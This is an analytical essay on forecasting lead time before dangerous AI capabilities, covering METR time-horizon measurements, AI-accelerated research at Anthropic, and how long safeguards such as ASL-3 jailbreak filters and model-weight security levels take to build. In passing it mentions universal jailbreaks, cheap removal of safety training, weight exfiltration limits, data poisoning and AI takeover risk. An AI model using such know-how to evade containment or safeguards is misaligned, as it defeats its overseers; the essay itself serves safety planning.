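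False alarms do harm when a response is hard to reverse. A country that had stopped training radiologists because of the prediction about them would have been short of doctors. False alarms can also make people slower to act on the next warning. After the laboratory results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, which is reasonable. Bova and colleagues describe a less reasonable reaction, in which developers facing a deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. In that case the testers would have found the danger promptly, but the developers' delay in deciding would still use up the notice.

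### When tests run out of hard tasks

Lead time also shrinks when testers can't tell how capable the current models are. A test gives a good estimate only if it includes tasks that the model fails. In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. METR explained that it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*).

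In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, though, the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide again, with its top at 5.5 times the estimate. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, uncertainty about the current level alone makes any lead time counted from Opus 4.6 uncertain by 13 months.

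The choice of tasks added to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40% but barely changed the estimates for most models. Errors in the human completion times may also have inflated the leading models' horizons. METR's rough correction was a 30% cut, but the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or almost two months of extra notice. A saturated test can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

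A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's chart, accepts that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was too long for the tests to measure accurately. It adds that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for every model, so differences between models are still generally significant. A forecaster could therefore see that models were improving without knowing how far they were from a threshold.

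On 8 May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it published results from harder tasks on 20 November. Horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would have more than tripled in those six months. Officials who planned to start a 24-month response when horizons reached 20 hours, so that it would finish by the time they reached a work-year, would have had no reliable way to tell when models passed the 20-hour level.

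### Time spent testing and publishing

Even a test with enough hard tasks takes time. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model, six for each task. The runs could finish in a day, but staff first have to set up access and find the software tools the model works best with. Some runs then fail and have to be restarted, and afterwards people check whether the model cheated. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two. Some models go unmeasured for much longer. When METR began warning about the 16-hour limit, its list of recent models without a measured horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

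A short delay in publishing test results can matter when a model makes a large jump. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began its 2026 survey on 20 April, when the longest published horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a level Todd dates to April. Panellists who answered before 8 May were probably working from an outdated figure, about half the new one. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year (3.4 hours for experts) were almost met before the survey closed.

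METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so its chart leaves out models that companies are still using privately. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and METR publishes its result a month later. By then the capability has existed for four months, which is longer than horizons currently take to double. The company's newest private model may have a horizon twice as long as the one officials have just read about.

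### How long testers take to notice a crossing

Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability tests also gives the expected delay. In the model, testers can miss a danger but never report one that doesn't exist. Danger rises by one level per period on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is level 5. Bova and colleagues vary the *sensitivity* of the tests, which is the rate at which they detect danger at each level.

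| Testing | Average delay, if testers notice the crossing | Chance they never notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tests at every level | 0.5 periods | Close to zero |
| Tests a quarter as sensitive, at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Sensitive tests up to level 6, very weak ones above | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Less sensitive tests up to level 6, very weak ones above | 1.27 periods | 40% |

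The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests are worse, because the average counts only the crossings that testers notice. Testers who haven't noticed a crossing by level 6 probably never will. An agency that reported only its average delay would therefore appear to improve if it cut its hardest tests.

Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse, with very weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above. This adds about one period to the delay, and until then testers badly underestimate how dangerous the models have become. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of AI and tests of more severe dangers.

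The periods are arbitrary, but if they stand for doublings, a delay of 1.5 doublings is 5.4 months at the current rate. If a response is supposed to start when models reach its trigger level, but officials wait for tests to confirm that they have, officials will have 5.4 months less to respond.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) also considers the cost of testing, using data from Kwa and colleagues. In those data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of having a model attempt it. Bova defines a full test as one that covers tasks ranging from those the model has a 90% chance of completing to those it has a 10% chance of completing. As horizons grow, this whole range moves towards longer tasks, so the cost of a full test doubles whenever the horizon does. The cost rises about threefold per year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about tenfold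 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Bova then simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030, with horizons doubling about every seven months. When the budget was too small for a full test, testers dropped the hardest tasks first. The threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. In each simulation, a computer drew a random set of affordable tasks and decided the model's successes and failures according to its predicted ability. Bova compared two ways of estimating capability from the results:

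- **A fitted curve**, like METR's, which can extend beyond the longest task in the test.
- **A weighted score**, which adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and counts harder levels for more. Bova uses it to represent the usual practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved.

With the fitted curve, testers noticed the crossing on time even after large budget cuts. They needed nearly the full budget to do so with the weighted score. Smaller budgets delayed detection and made it increasingly likely that they would not notice the crossing before 2030. Under the weighted score, even a perfect model can't reach the threshold if the hardest tasks are left out.

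This is a good reason to record how hard each task is, but the simulation favors the fitted curve because the simulated models' chances of success follow exactly the kind of curve that the method assumes. When METR used the same method on Opus 4.6, it had too few hard tasks and got a very wide interval. Better statistics can reduce the need for expensive tasks, but testers still need some tasks that the best models fail.

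### Warnings during training

A developer might get earlier notice by looking inside a model while training it. Some abilities appear abruptly while the model's average error falls smoothly, so they are hard to predict from the error alone. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether an internal change could give advance warning of one such ability in very small language models. The ability, called *induction*, is continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before. Before a model can do this, it usually develops a component that uses information from the previous word.

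Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, about 15% of the training run. Models that developed the component earlier almost always gained the ability earlier. A rule based on the average error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so in practice it detected the ability as it arrived. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all 10 models with a different design and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

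To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The rule raised no false alarms for these models. But in a language designed to make the rule fail, where looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, it raised false alarms for all ten models that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the rule required an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour as well as the component.

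The 975-step notice changed with training conditions. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled it. But across 80 training runs, the warning came at a roughly constant point, after about 84% of the time the ability took to appear. If that held for a large model that took four months to train, the warning would come at most 19 days ahead. That would be enough time for a developer to tighten security or pause the run, but not for hospitals to replace their software.

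Howe does not claim the method works for leading models. The method needs a known precursor, and researchers have not found one for most dangerous abilities. It also needs many comparable training runs, including some in which the ability cannot develop, but a company typically trains its largest model only once.

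## How AI-driven research could shorten the remaining time

Past doubling times reflect research that people did mostly by themselves. AI now does part of that research by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, so researchers find improvements sooner. Those improvements lead to better models, which speed up the next round of research. If this effect is strong enough, doublings take less and less time, and a lead time calculated from past growth is too long.

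Suppose the pace of progress itself doubles every *D* months. If *L* is the lead time at a constant pace, then:

**lead time = D × log₂(1 + 0.69 × L/D)**

The table applies this to the two illustrative thresholds used earlier, starting from the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated.

| Pace of progress | Lead time to a work-month | Lead time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
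| Stays constant | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 7.6 months | 14 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 6.4 months | 11 months |

A 12-month response started now would finish ten months before models reach the work-year threshold if the pace of progress stayed constant, two months before if the pace doubled every year, and a month after if it doubled every six months. Officials might not notice the acceleration in time to change their plans. If the pace doubled every year, models would be only about five weeks ahead of the constant trend after six months. That lead equals a third of a doubling in time horizon, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements of leading models.

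### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

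METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a score that combines many tests of AI. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

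Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The shape of the trend is also disputable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. This matters because a jump brings a threshold closer only once, while faster growth keeps reducing the lead time.

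METR's time horizons do not show a doubled pace, since their doubling time barely fell between January and November. But they cover public models from several companies, so they could miss a recent change inside one company. The Anthropic result does not justify halving the 3.6 months, because that figure covers several companies and some of the models behind it already come from the faster period.

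### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025, as they had before. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That acceleration came from people finding a better method and did not require feedback from AI.

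METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more. After accounting for the growth in computing power for research, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

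If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If AI caused less than half of the rise, it made progress less than 1.45 times as fast. A speed-up that comes from AI can grow as the models improve, but one that depends on more chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying them.

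Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the argument. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some weight because METR took no payment, disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague review that person's work.

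### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

The calculation assumes that progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the total, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

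Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important. Measuring each against its usual growth gives:

**speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)**

If computing power for experiments grows only at its usual rate, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Making progress two to three times faster therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

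Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. After several months of fast progress the easy improvements are gone, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. This raises the estimate to about ten, which Cotra calls very uncertain. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking and the meetings, not that each has a team of ten.

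The square makes the result sensitive to Tadepalli's objection. If computing power for experiments had grown to twice its usual level, the range would fall from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate, but people may overstate such gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of threefold, while respondents thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as useful as making employees four times faster at everything.

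Kwa (2026) tried to infer the speed-up from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The evidence for a large speed-up is therefore reasonable, but little supports the figure of ten apart from the calculation and the staff's own impressions.

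### Two thresholds for faster research

In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), Tom Davidson proposed a way for companies to get advance notice of this feedback. He set the danger level at AI that could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every four. Davidson thought tripling the pace would probably require AI that automates more than 75% of research tasks, and that progress might soon become faster still.

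The early warning is a doubling in the pace of software progress. A company detects it when it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. Measuring over such a long period makes a lucky streak less likely to set off the warning. A company that sees the warning should pause unless it already has strong protections.

Davidson cautions that a sudden acceleration would leave little time between the two levels. Even with a fairly gradual one, the warning can come too late. If the pace doubles every 12 months, it takes seven months to go from twice the old pace to three times, which is the danger level. But a warning based on three years' worth of progress in 18 months would come a month after that, when the company's current pace was about 3.2 times the old one, because the 18-month total includes the slower early months.

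Davidson suggests a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause. Under the same assumptions, this gives about four months' notice. For sudden jumps, he recommends testing whether AI can do many research tasks by itself, since a model that fails most of them is unlikely to triple the pace.

Cotra's estimate that algorithms are improving at two to three times the earlier pace would put Anthropic past Davidson's warning level and possibly at the danger level. The comparison is rough, because METR's baseline is 2024–25 and Davidson's is 2020–23.

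Cotra describes Anthropic's own threshold, which the company meets when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the securities filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

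The public evidence doesn't show which of these readings is right. The threshold falls in the middle of METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and the right baseline is debatable. Still, the dispute is over whether Anthropic has just crossed the threshold or is about to, which makes little difference to a response that takes a year.

More importantly, outsiders learned late that the speed-up may have exceeded a factor of 2. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

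On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before the public heard about it from an independent source. When an if-then commitment depends on such a threshold, a whole doubling can pass while people observe the crossing and decide how to respond.

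### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate when the feedback will produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. One extrapolates the growth in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Others extrapolate the growth in the speedup staff believe they get from AI, or in the amount of work AI does. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

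| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher | Notice from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 | 3 months |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | 8–10 months |
| Research speed-up gained per point of test score | July or December 2027 | 8–13 months |
| Share of work that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | About a year |
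| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 19 months |

The dates differ by about 16 months. Staff may overstate their speed-up, which would make the last date too early, but that method also leaves out the extra acceleration from automation, which would make it too late. When Lifland and colleagues also assumed that AI's speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, their full model gave a later date than February, because this implied less of the very rapid recent growth that the model had assumed.

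The methods are less independent than the table might suggest, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be much smaller, several dates would move together. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less than 50% likely.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, is among those most worried about the next year. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He saw a severe risk that AI systems take over from humanity even in the next 6 to 12 months, and put the chance for the year closer to 10% than 1%. He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without costly precautions.

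Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance that a response needing more than a year would finish after superintelligence arrives. His estimates are one expert's judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against, and they are not a prediction that a takeover will probably happen.

Other researchers expect more time. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo both think the chance is high enough that society needs a plan.

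### Work that AI still does poorly

Current models are weakest at some of the work that a self-sustaining speed-up would need. That work includes choosing which questions to pursue, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. According to Newsroom America, companies find it harder to train models for such choices because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models designed no test of AI that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

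These results suggest that AI cannot yet replace the people who make such judgements, though scoring arguments is quite different from running a research project. They are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up people who still choose the methods. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

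If people still have to do a fifth of the original work at their old speed, research labour can't become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Cotra's tenfold figure can be right only if people are left with at most a tenth of the work. METR's tests of judgement can't show how large that share is at Anthropic or how fast it is shrinking.

### Computing power and harder ideas

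Even AI with excellent judgement would have to wait for experiments to run. It would also use up the easy improvements sooner. Whether doublings keep getting shorter depends on which grows faster, research effort or the work that each new doubling requires:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in work required / growth in research effort)**

If the next doubling requires twice as much work but research effort has tripled, the doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last one, and forecasts based on the old trend overstate the time remaining. If effort has grown by only half, the doubling takes a third longer, and those forecasts understate the time remaining.

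In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the Anthropic evidence to assess each part of this loop. Better models seem to add much more research labour than he had expected. The evidence also counts against the most extreme view of computing limits, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. It does not test the more moderate view that these limits will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

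METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before the assessment, but is still unsure whether one will happen.

Even if a cap on the pace of AI progress prevented an intelligence explosion, there could still be little time to respond. If progress soon reached three times today's pace and stayed there, the lead time for a work-year threshold could fall from 22 months to just over seven.

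## How long technical safeguards and security take to build

Seven months would be long enough for a company to switch on safeguards it had already prepared, but not to design and build most safeguards from scratch. Engineers have to design a safeguard, build it, test it and deploy it across everything it should protect. Published durations often include only some of these stages, so estimates for the same safeguard can differ by years.

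### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic has published enough about one set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to put dates on most of the stages. One part makes it harder to get a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other protects the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

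Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) traces the work to September 2023, when Anthropic made an if-then commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy's 2026 version gives the exact date of the commitment, and Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, gives the date Anthropic announced that the protections were active. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the steps in between.

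| Stage | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Anthropic published its policy | 19 September 2023 |
| Design and early testing | Outside researchers joined a first programme that rewarded them for finding weaknesses | 2024 |
| Decision | Anthropic chose to protect its next top model whether or not it had to | Soon after February 2025 |
| Final testing | Outside researchers attacked the new filters on an existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Between February and May 2025 |
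| Activation | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections on | 22 May 2025 |
| Full operation | Work on several controls continued | After May 2025 |

The main new defence against misuse was a set of filters, separate language models that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which are borderline and which are clearly acceptable, and generated artificial examples of each. The filters focus on *universal jailbreaks*, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that someone trying to make a weapon would mostly need help over a long period, so blocking these jailbreaks matters more than blocking any single fact.

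For the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access must get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and only one megabyte can leave each second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's limits were not yet that effective.)

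Anthropic turned on all these protections without knowing whether Opus 4 needed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been safely below the threshold, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to learn from running them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on the tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

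Anthropic also explained that evaluations take longer as models get closer to a threshold. The observation and decision delay is therefore likely to be longest when time is short. Anthropic removed that delay by acting on the possibility of a crossing. A mistake would also have been easy to correct, because Anthropic could have gone back to its earlier protections. Until then, the filters would have used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests.

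The process took 20 months from commitment to activation, but less than three months from the decision to activation, because much of the design and early testing was already done by then. A company that started from nothing after a similar warning would probably need much longer than three months. It might need less than 20 months, since Anthropic had no dangerous model in 2023 that required it to hurry, and later companies can copy its published methods.

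Neither figure includes the time needed to reach full operation. In May 2025, the limits on outgoing data were preliminary, the filters covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still removing exceptions to its security controls. Repairing a working system is faster. Anthropic aimed to strengthen the filters within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak.

ASL-3 also does not cover theft of the weights by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by employees who can get access to systems that process the weights.

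### Keeping weights from a determined state

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once someone has its weights. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reports that his research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels, each based on the attackers it can probably stop.

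| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic protections |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections built into hardware, four layers |
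| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

According to RAND, a company that made security a priority could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These steps include keeping copies of the weights in a few closely watched places and letting fewer people use them. Nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND suggested that developing and installing the critical measures might take five years. It gave that figure as an example and didn't break down the work, so the figure shows only that the task takes years rather than months.

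The experts also disagreed about what the top levels should include. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a state that made an attack a top priority. Protection could come years sooner if the first group is right, but if the second is, no amount of notice would be enough to build protection against such a state.

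The SL5 Task Force, a group of security engineers and AI company staff founded in March 2025, has a more detailed plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company would keep out an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. The company would hold its model weights on a network with no outside connection, in shielded rooms where two authorised people are always present. Its AI chips would have to protect the weights even from the surrounding computers.

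Buildings, chips and staff take a long time to put in place. Chipmakers need years to develop security features and must include them in a chip's design before manufacturing starts, so a company that asks for them after a warning will have to wait for a later generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put these slow items in their first draft and left many faster measures for later versions. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then to activate it within six months of deciding to.

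As with ASL-3, the last step is short only if the preparation is complete. At the current rate, the time horizon doubles less than twice in six months but almost 17 times in five years. A company could reasonably wait for stronger evidence before activating SL5, but it would need to order the chips before that evidence arrives.

The task force's dates fit RAND's five years, which run from 2024 to 2029. This is weak confirmation, because the task force adopted RAND's security levels and its dates are goals. The task force's March 2026 draft was preliminary, so even the design stage was unfinished. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. No existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it at that level. Nevo proposes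 a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

Companies' progress has been slow. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some work on SL4. Both are informal judgements by people who know the industry, and neither suggests that companies were on course for SL5.

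Part of SL5 may also depend on discoveries, which nobody can schedule. Ladish thought securing weights needed no new fundamental science, and RAND avoided measures requiring novel research. But Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect models from outside data that attackers have designed to corrupt them. They found that the best available detection methods do not work against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs breakthroughs.

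Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights. The know-how behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, according to a separate RAND report. A limit on outgoing data that would delay someone stealing weights by weeks would not stop them from taking an idea that fits in a few lines of code.

### Why companies hesitate to promise extreme security

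Painter, METR's policy director, has helped companies write if-then commitments that require them to stop developing more capable models until the promised security is ready. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he gives several reasons companies find this hard to accept.

Fewer than 30 people can be enough to build a leading model, and a company of that size might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security. Experts also dispute whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, or for how long. A company that promises state-proof security may therefore be promising to halt its research indefinitely.

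Competition makes the promise harder to keep. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company may argue that its own restraint no longer makes anyone safer. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own limits for this reason. Early proposals for such policies let a company continue in that situation, provided it called for government action and told the authorities that the overall risk had become intolerable.

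Nevo adds that if someone steals or sabotages a company's model, the company suffers only a fraction of the harm, so it has too little reason to pay for the highest levels of protection. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. These problems can delay the start of the work, which lengthens the response even if the engineering goes to plan.

Still, Painter saw commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realised that missing protections could delay a new model. Early work of this kind made Anthropic's final step so short.

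### Alignment research

*Alignment research* tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Protecting a data centre from theft does not stop the model inside from working against its owners. Thiergart thinks that no containment could permanently hold an AI far smarter than people, but that strong containment could give people time to find something better.

Nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. Researchers have no agreed list of the remaining problems and no test that would prove they had finished, whereas security engineers can list the buildings, chips and background checks they need and estimate how long each takes. Without a response time for alignment, nobody can calculate how much time a warning would leave to spare, and even a very early warning might come too late.

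Forecasters and developers disagree about whether technical safeguards and security will take closer to a year or a decade to build. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. It has already taken into account companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, and it calls those plans nebulous.

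Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In his November 2026 essay, to which Lifland was replying, Amodei wrote that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though he also wants to pace development. Lifland infers that Amodei considers a slowdown within the United States sufficient, but notes that Amodei does not explicitly say so.

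Both men think safe AI is achievable, but they disagree about how long it will take to be confident that AI is safe. Neither can point to a comparable problem that researchers have solved on a known schedule. Amodei runs a company that profits from continuing development, which is a reason to want stronger evidence for the optimistic view, but it doesn't make the pessimistic estimate precise. Plans should allow for the possibility that the work takes "many years", even though that estimate isn't based on measurement.

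### Whether AI can speed up the response

AI that accelerates AI research could also help people build safeguards. The clearest example is *formal verification*, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that ordinary testing doesn't try.

Until recently, formal verification was too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines for each line of code.

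In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argued that writing proofs is nearly ideal work for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checking program rejects the proof and the model has to try again. If this makes verification much cheaper, people can afford to verify much more software.

How useful a proof is depends on what it proves. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires. A narrower proof might show only that a program cannot crash with a memory error. That rules out an important type of weakness, but a program without memory errors can still give a stranger access to private files.

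People also have to check that a proof establishes the property they care about. The company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this took one to two times as long as writing the research paper and uncovered a real bug. Staff found most of the problems only after building a tool to help them review the work. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that AI has cut verification from years to weeks or months for some projects, and that human review is a growing share of the remaining work.

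Even if the software were perfect, a spy could still bribe an employee, tamper with a chip on its way to the data centre or enter the building. AI can do less to speed up defences against these attacks.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Research that AI can do by itself would speed up most, while work that depends on human institutions or physical construction would lag behind. People would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, without being able to make them much faster than today.

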